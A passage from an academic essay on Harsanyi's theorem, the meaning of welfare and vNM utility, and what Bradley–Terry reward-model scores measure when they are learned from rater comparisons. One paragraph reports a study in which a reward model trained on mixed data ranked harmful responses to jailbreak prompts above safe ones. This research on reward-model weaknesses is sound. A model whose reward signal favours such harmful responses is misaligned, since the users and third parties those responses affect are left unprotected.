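Weymark found that another of Broome's proposals relies on a strength-of-preference relation as well as the vNM axioms. With such a relation, we can compare changes and say, for example, whether Ann prefers fame to the quiet career more strongly than she prefers the quiet career to obscurity. This information is enough to build a cardinal scale, but Harsanyi's premises don't include it.

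### Was "welfare" ever a definite quantity?

Greaves thinks the critics have misunderstood what kind of question they are asking. When they ask whether vNM utility matches welfare, they assume that "welfare" already referred to a single cardinal quantity. She argues that it probably didn't before the 1940s.

She compares this to a team storing cubic packages in a room with doorways of various widths. Someone asks whether a package twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length. But the doorway needs to be only about 1.41 times as wide if the phrase means twice the face area, and about 1.26 times as wide if it means twice the volume. We can say which of two cubes is bigger without choosing a measure, because side length, face area and volume all put cubes in the same order. But ordinary usage doesn't fix what "twice as big" means,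 so the question has no answer until someone chooses a measure.

On this account, "welfare" was in a similar state. People could often agree on which lives were better for those living them, and they agreed on some comparisons of size, such as that a hundred dollars does more for a poor person than for a well-off one. But this usage fits several cardinal scales, some of which match vNM utility and some of which don't. The claim that overall goodness is the sum of welfare was therefore true on some readings and false on others. Harsanyi could stipulate that differences in welfare have the same ratios as differences in vNM utility, and then ask whether utilitarianism in that sense is true. Given its premises, the theorem implies that it is, or at least that weighted utilitarianism is.

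Physicists have done something similar with "mass". Newtonians held that momentum is mass times velocity, and that an object's mass doesn't change with its speed. In special relativity, no quantity satisfies both claims. Relativistic mass satisfies the first and rest mass the second. Physics textbooks that define "mass" as one or the other make an old word more precise. Greaves adds that such stipulations have to respect existing usage, since nobody could eradicate poverty by redefining "the eradication of poverty" as owning a powerful particle accelerator.

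Sen might insist that we know by introspection what amounts of welfare are. Greaves answers that a feeling of understanding can't give a word its meaning. If someone claimed to know by introspection whether the Prime Minister's house is "blorg", a word with no other use, there would be nothing for them to detect. She also rejects the opposite view, that a term has meaning only if it comes with its own measurement procedure. On that view, "force" and "mass" would be meaningless, because they can't be defined separately in Newtonian mechanics. So she doesn't defend Harsanyi by saying that only what shows up in choices is real.

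### Other scales for welfare

The argument would be seriously weakened if some other cardinal scale fitted ordinary talk about welfare better than vNM utility does. Other cardinal scales are easy to create, by taking the square root or the cube of vNM utility, but there is usually no reason to think that the result is what people meant by "welfare". Greaves knew of three attempts to define a scale independently of vNM utility, and of only one that anyone had defended in print.

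One attempt assumes that welfare is happiness and that there are only finitely many levels of happiness between any two. We can then measure the difference between two levels by counting the steps from one to the other. This fails if happiness varies continuously. Another attempt looks for a physical scale. If happiness turned out to depend on how often certain neurons fire, or on the concentration of a hormone, those quantities would supply the units. Whether any such scale exists depends on the biology.

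The remaining attempt uses the parts of a life, such as health, education, housing and food. The ranking of lives might be separable, meaning that whether one combination of health and education is better than another doesn't depend on housing or food, and likewise for every other group of parts. Under some further conditions, we can then represent how good a life is as a sum of contributions from its parts, which fixes a scale up to its zero and unit. The vNM construction relies on the same mathematics, with the possible outcomes of a lottery in place of the parts of a life. But separability is much less plausible for lives than for lotteries. For example, whether a house with stairs is better than a smaller one on a single floor can depend on someone's health.

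Greaves argues that the biological scales are also less closely connected to what matters. Someone might be able to distinguish a hundred steps between two miserable states and only ten between two happy ones, even though moving between the happy states matters just as much. A scale based on judgements about which risks are worth taking for someone's sake at least reflects how much the outcomes matter. She calls her case inconclusive, but thinks it more likely that the meaning of "welfare" was indeterminate, or matched vNM utility all along, than that it was definitely something else.

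This seems a good answer to the charge that Harsanyi changed the subject, but it gives him less than he wanted. If "welfare" really was indeterminate, other people may make it precise in other ways. Suppose one theorist measures welfare by vNM utility and another by its square. Both accept the theorem's premises and agree on every policy. The first calls the resulting view utilitarian, the second calls it prioritarian, and neither is mistaken. The theorem would then support one precise version of utilitarianism without refuting those who reject utilitarianism in another sense.

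The argument also depends on what the orderings rank. Greaves takes them to rank what is better for each person, so it is reasonable to hope that vNM utility will respect ordinary judgements about welfare. Harsanyi took them to be preferences. In the earlier example of someone who preferred a gamble on \$1,000 to \$500 for certain, vNM utility rose more with the second \$500 than with the first. If that person is poor, most people would say that the first \$500 does them more good. Calling their utility "welfare" would contradict that judgement and so break the rule that a stipulation must respect existing usage.

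### Starting from an independent utilitarian

Philippe Mongin tried a more direct approach in 2002. He assumed that people have cardinal preferences, which rank changes from one sure outcome to another by size, and added an axiom to connect these with preferences between lotteries. In the fruit example, the vNM utilities were 1 for a banana, 0.7 for a strawberry, 0.3 for an apple and 0 for a coconut. A coin toss between a banana and a coconut is as good as one between a strawberry and an apple, since both have an expected utility of 0.5. Under this axiom, the improvement from a strawberry to a banana must then be as large as the improvement from a coconut to an apple.

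With this axiom, vNM utility does measure the size of improvements. But someone who agrees with Sen will ask why we can infer anything about the sizes of improvements from two coin tosses being equally good, and the axiom just assumes that we can. Fleurbaey and Mongin later called the strategy question-begging for this reason. They also doubted that Harsanyi would have accepted cardinal preferences, since most economists define preference as ordinal.

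Their 2015 manuscript argues indirectly. They imagine a classical utilitarian who has never thought about risk and who ranks sure outcomes by adding up welfare numbers $u_1^*, \dots, u_n^*$ that are comparable between people. Each person also has a vNM utility $u_i$ that represents their own ranking of lotteries. At the start, they assume only that $u_i^*$ and $u_i$ rank sure outcomes in the same order, so $u_i = f_i(u_i^*)$ for some increasing function $f_i$, which could be the square root, as in the earlier example with Ann and Bob.

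The important assumption comes next. Fleurbaey and Mongin suppose that the utilitarian's ranking of sure outcomes can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference. The extended ranking has a vNM utility $u$, and Harsanyi's theorem applies to it. With suitable zeros, and with two people,

$$u = b_1 u_1 + b_2 u_2.$$

For sure outcomes, $u$ also has to agree with the utilitarian's ranking, so it must be an increasing function $f$ of total welfare. Putting the two together gives

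$$f(u_1^* + u_2^*) = b_1 f_1(u_1^*) + b_2 f_2(u_2^*).$$

Now suppose Ann gains one unit of welfare and Bob loses one. Total welfare stays the same, so the left-hand side does too. On the right, the rise in Ann's term must cancel the fall in Bob's. If Bob always starts from the same level, the fall in his term is always the same, so an extra unit must add the same amount to Ann's term whether she starts badly off or well off. Given that the functions are continuous and that welfare levels can vary independently, $f_1$ must be a straight line. The same argument applies to Bob. So each person's vNM utility is their welfare with a different zero and unit.

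The last step applies Harsanyi's theorem to any other observer whose ranking of lotteries satisfies the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference. This observer ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of vNM utilities, which the earlier steps showed is a weighted sum of welfare. The weights can still be unequal, which Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge is a weakness from a utilitarian point of view.

To see the effect of the assumption about lotteries, suppose that vNM utility is the square root of welfare. A classical utilitarian thinks that 100 units for Ann and none for Bob is as good as the reverse, since both total 100. By independence, a coin toss between the two is as good as either. Ann and Bob are each indifferent, as before, between this toss and 25 units for certain. By Pareto indifference, the toss is therefore as good as 25 units for each of them. That outcome totals only 50, so the utilitarian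 would have to rank a total of 50 as equal to a total of 100.

The theorem therefore allows vNM utility to be the square root of welfare, but shows that no classical utilitarian can then accept Harsanyi's conditions for lotteries. Fleurbaey and Mongin call the assumption that a classical utilitarian does accept them the cornerstone of their argument. They defend it by pointing out that Harsanyi imposes these conditions on every social observer, so he could hardly exempt a utilitarian one, and that Sen's objection isn't to the conditions themselves. This is a fair reply on Harsanyi's behalf, but someone who thinks that people are cautious about risks to their welfare, and that society should still maximise expected total welfare, has a reason to reject Pareto indifference. Fleurbaey and Mongin treat doubts about the vNM axioms or the Pareto principle as the serious way to avoid their conclusion.

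Greaves objects to both the connecting-axiom version of this approach and the later one. Both add a new symbol for "true" welfare and then state axioms about it. She argues that if "welfare" had no definite cardinal meaning beforehand, the symbol is "just so much uninterpreted mathematics", and calling it welfare doesn't give it a meaning.

This is a strong objection to the idea that the theorem is a discovery about an independent quantity. But the theorem is still informative if she is right. We can use it to test any proposed scale of welfare by asking whether someone who adds up welfare on that scale could accept Harsanyi's conditions for lotteries. Only scales that match vNM utility pass. So people who accept the conditions and want to be utilitarians have a reason to make "welfare" precise in the way she recommends.

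### Keeping welfare and attitudes to risk apart

The remaining accounts treat vNM utility as a mixture. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, argue that a person's attitude to risk depends on both the marginal utility of money and an independent attitude to "pure risk". Dietrich also separates welfare from attitudes to risks in welfare, and tries to measure both.

Suppose Ann turns down fair bets for money. Perhaps each extra dollar adds less to her welfare than the last, and she is neutral about risks to her welfare. Or perhaps each dollar adds the same amount, and she dislikes risks to her welfare. Each dollar might even add more than the last, and she dislikes such risks intensely. All three explanations can fit the same vNM utility function, so we can't tell from her choices between lotteries which is right without some further assumption.

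Dietrich assumes that a person's attitude to risks in welfare is constant. If a coin toss between welfare levels of 1 and 2 is as good for Ann as 1.4 for certain, then a toss between 2 and 3 must be as good as 2.4 for certain. It follows that vNM utility $U$ and welfare $W$ are related by

$$U = \frac{e^{\rho W} - 1}{\rho}, \qquad W = \frac{\log(1 + \rho U)}{\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is negative for people who dislike risks in welfare and positive for people who like them. If $\rho$ is zero, we read the formulas as $U = W$, which is Bernoulli's hypothesis.

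To find $\rho$, he assumes that welfare has no upper or lower limit. If $\rho$ is negative, utility approaches $-1/\rho$ as welfare rises but never reaches it. So if Ann's utility approaches a ceiling of 4, her $\rho$ is −0.25. He also fixes the zero and unit by choosing a reference situation, such as the poverty line. There, welfare and utility are both 0, and both rise by one unit per dollar for very small gains.

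Dietrich's measure of welfare can be quite different from vNM utility. Economists often assume that people have constant relative risk aversion, which means that their attitude to gambling a given percentage of their wealth doesn't depend on how wealthy they are. Suppose the reference point is \$10,000 and Ann's coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2. Her utility then rises by 5,000 when her wealth goes from \$10,000 to \$20,000, but by only 2,500 when it goes from \$20,000 to \$40,000. On Dietrich's measure, her welfare rises by about 6,930 each time. The welfare function is the same for every coefficient, and it equals utility only if the coefficient is 1. With a coefficient of 0.5, Ann would still avoid fair bets for money, but she would count as liking risks to her welfare.

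These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Dietrich derives a constant attitude to risk from two further principles about preferences, but readers can reject those too. The value of $\rho$ depends on how utility behaves at extreme levels of wealth, which few people make choices about. And as Dietrich recognises, the choice of reference point treats everyone as alike in welfare at that point, which is questionable if we want to compare people. So the proposal weakens one argument for Bernoulli's hypothesis, that nobody has an alternative that draws only on rankings of lotteries, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis. Those who think "welfare" was indeterminate could accept this measure as another way of making it precise.

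If welfare and vNM utility do differ, utilitarians have to decide how to treat risk. In the square-root example, the choice is between a coin toss that gives either Ann or Bob 100 units and the other none, and 36 units each for certain. A utilitarian who maximises expected total welfare prefers the toss, by 100 to 72, although Ann and Bob would both rather have the 36 units. Another might replace each person's side of the toss with the sure amount that is just as good for them, which is 25 units each, or 50 in total. This agrees with Ann and Bob's preference but violates the vNM axioms, because it values the toss at 50 even though it values each possible result at 100. Dietrich shows that, in general, the first approach satisfies the vNM axioms and the second satisfies the Pareto principle. Adding vNM utilities satisfies both, but need not maximise total welfare. He also suggests a compromise,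 in which society ranks sure outcomes by total welfare and adopts its members' average attitude to risk when ranking risky options.

One can also keep Harsanyi's sum and change what it is supposed to measure. Dietrich mentions that Cibinel defended such a position, the risk priority view, in 2025. On this reading, each person's vNM utility measures how much their welfare counts morally, which depends on their own attitude to risk. Ordinary prioritarians convert welfare into moral value in the same way for everyone, but on the risk priority view the conversion can differ from person to person.

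Suppose Ann is cautious and her utility is ten times the square root of her welfare, while Bob is neutral about risk and his utility equals his welfare. Welfare and utility both run from 0 to 100. We can give 36 units of welfare to only one of them. If both have nothing, helping Ann adds 60 to the sum of their utilities and helping Bob adds 36, so we should help Ann. If both have 64 units, helping Ann adds 20 and helping Bob adds 36, so we should help Bob.

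This is hard to accept at first, because we know what each person will get, and most people think it shouldn't matter who gets it. A defender can ask what Ann and Bob would have agreed to before they knew whether they would both have 0 or 64. If a coin toss always decided who got the extra units, Ann's expected utility would be 60 and Bob's would be 50. Under the rule that helps Ann in the bad case and Bob in the good one, Ann's rises to 70 and Bob's stays at 50, so the rule is better for Ann in advance and no worse for Bob. But it is not obvious that what people would have accepted in advance should decide who gets help once everyone knows the facts. The verdicts also depend on how we scale the two utilities. If we multiplied Bob's by two, we would help him in both cases.

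### What each answer requires

Each account gives conditions under which we may read a person's vNM utilities as amounts of welfare, and relies on an assumption that Harsanyi's three premises don't include.

| Account | What we must accept before reading vNM utility as welfare |
|---|---|
| Broome | Amounts of good get their meaning from judgements about risk and about trade-offs between people. |
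| Greaves | "Welfare" had no definite cardinal meaning that conflicts with vNM utility, and the orderings rank what is better for each person. |
| Mongin's connecting axiom | We can compare the sizes of improvements, and equally good coin tosses reveal equal improvements. |
| Fleurbaey and Mongin | Utilitarians have a separate measure of welfare, and their ranking extends to lotteries under the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference. |
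| Dietrich | The person is neutral about risks to their welfare. Otherwise we have to convert utility into welfare first. |
| Risk priority view | The person is neutral about risks to their welfare. Otherwise the utilities measure how much their welfare counts morally. |

Someone who accepts one of these answers still needs a common unit for Ann's and Bob's utilities before treating their unweighted sum as total welfare.

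## What does a Bradley–Terry score measure?

Harsanyi's utilities come from rankings of lotteries, while reward scores come from raters' choices between pairs of responses. A response gets a high score if raters usually choose it over the alternatives. To compare utilities with reward scores, we first need to know what a difference of one or two points in reward score means.

### Leads in score are log-odds

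Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a response wins a comparison is a logistic function of its lead in score. We can reverse that function to turn a chance into a lead:

$$r_i - r_j = \ln\frac{P(i \succ j)}{1 - P(i \succ j)}.$$

The difference between two responses' Bradley–Terry scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose one over the other, or the log-odds. If raters choose A over B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and A's score is higher by ln 3, about 1.10. If they choose A 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 and the difference is ln 9, about 2.20. The second difference is twice the first because 9 is the square of 3.

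A win rate of 99% gives a lead of 4.60, and 99.9% gives 6.91. So when one response nearly always wins, small differences in frequency make large differences in score, and measuring them would take thousands of comparisons of the same pair. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any given pair. The reward model therefore has to estimate each frequency from the choices raters made between other, similar responses.

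Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any prediction. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use this freedom to set one response's reward to zero. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt $x$, so an amount $c(x)$ added to both scores cancels out of their difference. Suppose two answers to a tax question score 3 and 1, and two poems written for another prompt score −4 and −6. We can't conclude that the tax answers are better than the poems, because the scores would fit the data equally well if we added 7 to both poems' scores. For the same reason, developers can't easily pick a score above which a response is good enough, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) notes. The constant doesn't matter when a system only has to choose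 between responses to one prompt, since $c(x)$ shifts all their scores equally.

The better tax answer and the better poem each lead by 2 points, and the added amounts can't change those leads. A 2-point lead means that raters would choose the better response about 88% of the time. It is harder to tell whether the two improvements are equally large.

### Value plus noise

To interpret log-odds as amounts of something, such as helpfulness, we need an account of where the choices come from. Suppose each response $i$ has a value $v_i$, and that a rater's impression of it on a given occasion is $v_i + s\epsilon_i$. Here $\epsilon_i$ is a random error and $s$ sets the size of the choice noise, the variation that makes the same comparison come out differently on different occasions. The rater picks $i$ over $j$ if

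$$v_i + s\epsilon_i > v_j + s\epsilon_j, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \epsilon_j - \epsilon_i < \frac{v_i - v_j}{s}.$$

If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution. The chance that the inequality holds is therefore

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\left(\frac{v_i - v_j}{s}\right).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $r = v/s$, apart from the arbitrary constant. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, call this kind of account a random utility model and note that other error distributions give other curves.

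A Bradley–Terry score is an item's value divided by the size of the noise in raters' judgments. If A is 2 units more valuable than B and the noise has size 1, A leads by 2 points and wins 88% of comparisons. If the raters are in a hurry and the noise has size 4, A leads by half a point and wins 62%, although neither value has changed.

If $s$ is the same for every pair, dividing by it only changes the unit, so ratios of score differences match ratios of value differences and the score is cardinal. But suppose the noise $s$ is 0.5 for two short summaries, which raters find easy to compare, and 3 for two long proofs, which they find hard to compare. If one summary is better than the other by 1 unit of value and one proof is better than the other by 3 units, the better summary leads by 2 points and the better proof by only 1. The score difference between the summaries is then twice that between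 the proofs, although the value difference is a third as large.

The form of the noise matters as well as its size. A 99% win rate implies a lead 4.2 times as large as a 75% win rate does if the noise is logistic, but 3.4 times as large if the noise is normally distributed.

Economists knew long before reward models that choice frequencies might fix a cardinal scale. *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (Debreu, 1958) gave conditions under which they do, without assuming a logistic or any other particular curve. The main one, the quadruple condition, is that if A beats B at least as often as C beats D, then A beats C at least as often as B beats D. Utility differences have this property because $u_A - u_B \ge u_C - u_D$ rearranges to $u_A - u_C \ge u_B - u_D$. If there are also enough options to fill the gaps between any two, utilities exist whose differences have the same order as the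 choice frequencies, and only their zero and unit are arbitrary. *Probabilising the consumer* (Lenfant, 2018) discusses the quadruple condition in a history of models of choice frequencies.

With enough data, we could find out which curve is right. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A's lead over C is twice its lead over B. A should then beat C 90% of the time if the noise is logistic and 91% if it is normal. But all of this requires the same curve to apply to every pair.

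Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, distinguish utilities that are cardinal outright from those that are cardinal only within a chosen format of representation. Bradley–Terry scores are the second kind. We predict choice frequencies from differences between scores, but we could predict the same frequencies from ratios of the positive strengths $e^{r_i}$. Differences therefore have a special role only because we chose to represent the frequencies that way.

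Also, an option that is chosen more often isn't necessarily preferred more strongly. The philosopher Patrick Suppes promoted choice frequencies as one way to measure utility differences, but Baccelli and Mongin find it unclear whether he thought those differences measured strength of preference. Lenfant reports that one axiom in the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen's theory of choice implies that a rational consumer always takes a bundle that has more of something and less of nothing, however small the extra amount. A bundle with one extra grape would then be chosen every time over the same bundle without it, so its lead in log-odds would be infinite, even though the consumer might only slightly prefer it.

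### When raters disagree

So far, all the variation has come from noise in a single judge's impressions. In a real dataset, annotators also differ from one another, so Halpern and colleagues define $P(i \succ j)$ as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers $i$ to $j$.

Suppose 70% of raters always prefer A to B and 30% always prefer B to A, so no rater's judgement is noisy. A Bradley–Terry model still scores A higher than B by ln(7/3), about 0.85. This gap depends on the share of raters who prefer A, not on how strongly they prefer it. It would be the same if the majority only slightly preferred A and the minority thought A dangerous, or if the majority felt strongly and the minority didn't. Some developers replace several raters' judgements with the majority's choice before training. The score then doesn't reflect even the vote share, because a 55% majority is recorded the same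 way as a 95% one.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. To put numbers on this, suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of value each from reading about the grant and the other 20% gain 20 units each. Including the information then adds 3.2 units per user on average. But a response that includes it loses 80% of comparisons with one that omits it, so its Bradley–Terry score is lower by ln 4, about 1.39, and training makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

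With more than two responses, Bradley–Terry scores can be compared with a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to the other responses in the comparison set. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry scores rank responses in the same order as their Borda counts if there are unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and the reward model can give each response any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. If a response wins more often on average than its score predicts, raising the score reduces the loss. So at the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. A higher score means a higher average predicted win rate, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by Borda count.

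Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of B and C by 60% to 40%, and B beats C unanimously. Against the other two responses, A wins 60% of the time on average, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. The fitted scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. B leads A by 0.31 even though most raters prefer A to B. If the dataset compared only A and B, A would lead by ln 1.5, about 0.41. So the gap between two responses can depend on which other responses are in the comparisons. This matters in practice because, as Halpern and colleagues note, language models tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer, and the number of copies in a dataset is partly an accident of sampling.

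Siththaranjan and colleagues also show how the Borda count differs from average utility. A response's Borda count is the average of its percentiles in each rater's own ranking. A rater's favourite response gets the same percentile whether the rater likes it slightly more than the runner-up or much more, so strong feelings count for less than they would in an average of utilities.

The two rank responses the same way if raters' departures from the average utility are independent and have the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any procedure for turning comparisons alone into scores will, for some population, rank responses differently from their average utility, even with unlimited data. In the Pell Grant example, the comparisons would be the same if the poorer students gained only 1 unit each, but mentioning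 the grant would then lower average utility.

The data can also mix comparisons made under different instructions. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on all the comparisons and tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a system into giving a harmful response. The model scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons. But the harmlessness-only model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful response to ordinary prompts.

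Training a separate reward model for each objective removes this mixture but leaves others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that estimate a distribution of utilities for each response, with a spread that can vary. On the harmlessness comparisons alone, one version estimated that 23% of the variation in utility came from factors other than the response, and another estimated 47%. The estimates probably differ so much because the two versions assume different kinds of distribution.

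### Noise that differs between pairs

A single careful rater can cause similar problems. Raters have limited time, and some differences are easier to notice than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by writing the log-odds as

$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j).$$

The multiplier $\beta_{ij}$ measures how much attention the pair gets. It equals $1/s$, with a separate noise size $s$ for each pair. The term $\eta_{ij}$ is a default, such as a habit of choosing the response that appears first.

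In this model, raters can split evenly over a pair either because the responses are about equally good or because one is much better in a way that is hard to see, such as giving a correct dosage where the other gives a plausible wrong one. In both cases, the responses get similar Bradley–Terry scores, as if they differed little in value. According to Lenfant, the economist Jacob Marschak similarly found in the 1950s that someone who wavers between two options may like them equally or may not know enough about them, and that choice frequencies can't separate the two explanations.

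Xing proves a general version of this. Even with no defaults, any set of values that puts the winner of each pair above the loser can fit the choice frequencies perfectly, as long as the attention multipliers are free to vary. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. These frequencies fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with A and C equally far from B. But they also fit very different values:

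| Values of A, B, C | Noise for A and B | Noise for B and C | Noise for A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 8.19 | 0.91 | 4.55 |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 0.09 | 1.73 | 0.91 |

In the second row, A is far better than B but the difference is hard to see, while in the third, A is barely better but the difference is obvious. More comparisons of the same kind would only measure the same three frequencies more precisely. If we allow defaults too, any values will fit, including ones that rank C highest.

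The Bradley–Terry model assumes the first row, and a good fit doesn't confirm that assumption, though a bad fit can count against it. If a set of scores reproduces the log-odds, the log-odds around any loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, must add up to zero. Xing gives an example in which they don't. A, B and C have values 2, 1 and 0. A beats B and C about 60% of the time each, and B beats C about 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. The better response wins more often than not in every pairing, but the fitted scores put B above A. The pattern is nearly the same as in the example with two groups of raters, so we can't tell from the frequencies whether disagreement or inattention produced it.

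Xing ran this test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. In a set of 15,001 votes between 32 models, no set of scores could reproduce 4.2% of the variation in log-odds. Sampling error alone would produce about 2.5%, and would reach 4.2% less than one time in a hundred. So no single score per model fits those votes exactly, although the misfit is small. The result is weaker if ties count as half a win for each side. It also doesn't show that uneven attention caused the misfit, since the votes come from many people and many prompts.

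A perception experiment that Xing reanalysed gives more direct evidence that noise varies. Twenty-five people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the true size of each difference was known. The same difference produced log-odds six times as large for the most sensitive participant as for the least sensitive. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but response times carried some. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging angles is much simpler than judging answers to questions, but annotation companies often record response times and could use them in the same way.

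### Asking raters how much it matters

Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers should collect a different kind of data. They compare fixing an obvious spelling error in a response with correcting dangerously wrong medical advice. Raters would choose the improved version nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements the same large lead, though the medical correction matters far more. In terms of $r = v/s$, fixing the spelling error makes only a small difference in value, but there is even less noise, so the ratio is large.

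The sizes matter because they can affect which prompts gain at the expense of others during training. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 comparisons through a training run, the average loss fell, but for 27% of the prompts the loss ended higher than it began.

Their impossibility theorem states that if the data record only which of two responses to the same prompt is better, no training method can always select the model that the developer likes best. Suppose one candidate model is better on a medical prompt and the other is better on a spelling prompt. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the medical prompt and the other about the spelling prompt. They supply identical data, so any training method must return the same model to both, and one developer gets the model they like less.

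The theorem is correct, but it assumes noiseless comparisons, in which the better response always wins. Defenders of the Bradley–Terry model could answer that real choices are noisy and that the noise reveals the sizes. The theorem doesn't refute that answer, but the spelling example and the results of Xing and of Siththaranjan and colleagues are stronger reasons to doubt it.

To measure directly how much raters preferred one response to another, Whitfill and Slocum hired five raters and collected more than 25,000 judgements of hypothetical willingness to pay. For each pair, the rater chose the better response and stated the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the worse one. In some of the data, raters instead compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1. The raters reported that adding an amount took about 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone. Whitfill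 and Slocum then divided each rater's amounts by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale.

The amounts were more tightly bunched than a logistic distribution, with thinner tails. Whitfill and Slocum count this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, but the evidence is weak. The model implies a logistic spread for repeated judgements of *one* pair, and pooling thousands of pairs with different gaps can produce another shape even if the model is right.

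Whitfill and Slocum also trained one language model on the choices and another on the amounts. The first used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model itself instead of training a separate reward model. The second used a variant that fits the stated amounts by least squares. They then used the score differences implied by each model to predict willingness to pay for new pairs. The mean squared error was 55.92% lower for the model trained on amounts. This shows that the amounts contain a consistent signal that the choices lack, but not that the signal is importance, because the test only measured how well each model predicted willingness to pay.

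A better test is to ask raters which whole model they prefer. Whitfill and Slocum made this feasible by using pairs of simplified models that differed on only three prompts. In 401 trials, training on amounts favoured the rater's preferred model 90.3% of the time, against 83.3% for training on choices. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%. This is the strongest evidence in the study, since the raters' overall judgement is separate from the amounts they stated for each prompt.

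In a simulation, an existing reward model played the part of the raters. A language model trained on the exact differences in reward earned 50% more reward on average than one that learned only which response was better. That was a favourable setting, because the simulated amounts had no errors. With the real amounts, the results were mixed:

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
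| Favours the response that raters preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI system | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, where the difference was one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the difference was one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on amounts barely changed how often the model favoured the preferred response. The model did better on pairs that mattered more and worse on style, as we would expect if training traded minor improvements for major ones. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning were almost the same for both methods. Most of the gains were a few percentage points, and they varied with how far training let the model move from its starting point. At one setting, the advantage on pairs weighted by willingness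 to pay was 28 points instead of 4.

### Is willingness to pay a sound measure of importance?

Baccelli and Mongin trace the idea to a 1955 paper by Suppes and Muriel Winet, who proposed measuring utility differences by what a person would pay to exchange one option for another. Baccelli and Mongin point out that this brings in money, which was not among the original options. For the method to work, preferences over money must not depend on which option the person has, and for any two options, some sum of money must exactly make up for the difference between them.

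Whitfill and Slocum make the stronger assumption that utility is quasi-linear in money. An extra dollar then always adds the same amount of utility, so an improvement worth \$5 is five times as large as one worth \$1. This is reasonable for small sums but less reasonable for the medical example, where a rater might think that no sum makes up for dangerous advice, or might be unable to afford as much as avoiding it is worth to them. Willingness to pay is therefore most likely to understate the largest differences in value.

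Willingness to pay also depends on wealth. Dividing each rater's amounts by their standard deviation prevents a rich rater from dominating, but it also removes any real difference in how much raters care. If every improvement matters ten times as much to Ann as to Bob, their adjusted amounts will be the same. Whitfill and Slocum justify the division with a theorem that lets us multiply all the rewards by a common factor. But the theorem concerns only the developer's preferences and doesn't permit a different factor for each rater. The adjustment makes sense if the raters are all estimating the same quantity in different units. The raters agreed only about 67% of the time on a small test set, so some of them may have been estimating different things.

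Raters who state an amount without paying it also have little reason to be careful. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research that found no major difference between stated and actual payments. But that research looked at ordinary goods and public projects, which people may find easier to price than a better answer to someone else's question. A rater might report what the answer is worth to them, to the user, or to everyone it affects. These amounts can differ widely for harmlessness, because the people at risk from a harmful response are often not the ones who asked for it.

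Amounts have one clear advantage over votes when raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters report utilities and we fit scores to them by least squares, the scores converge to the average utility instead of the Borda count. In the Pell Grant example, the 20% who gain a great deal would then outweigh the 80% who lose a little. But a few raters who hold extreme views or are willing to exaggerate would also gain influence. Stated amounts can also reflect only the differences that raters notice. Raters who miss a wrong dosage will offer as little for the correct answer as for slightly better wording.

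## Are reward scores the utilities that Harsanyi's theorem is about?

A vNM utility predicts how someone ranks lotteries, while a Bradley–Terry score predicts how often raters, who never see a lottery, choose one response over another. Because researchers call both numbers "utilities", they can easily apply Harsanyi's theorem to scores without noticing that they haven't shown the scores to be vNM utilities.

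### How AI researchers use the theorem

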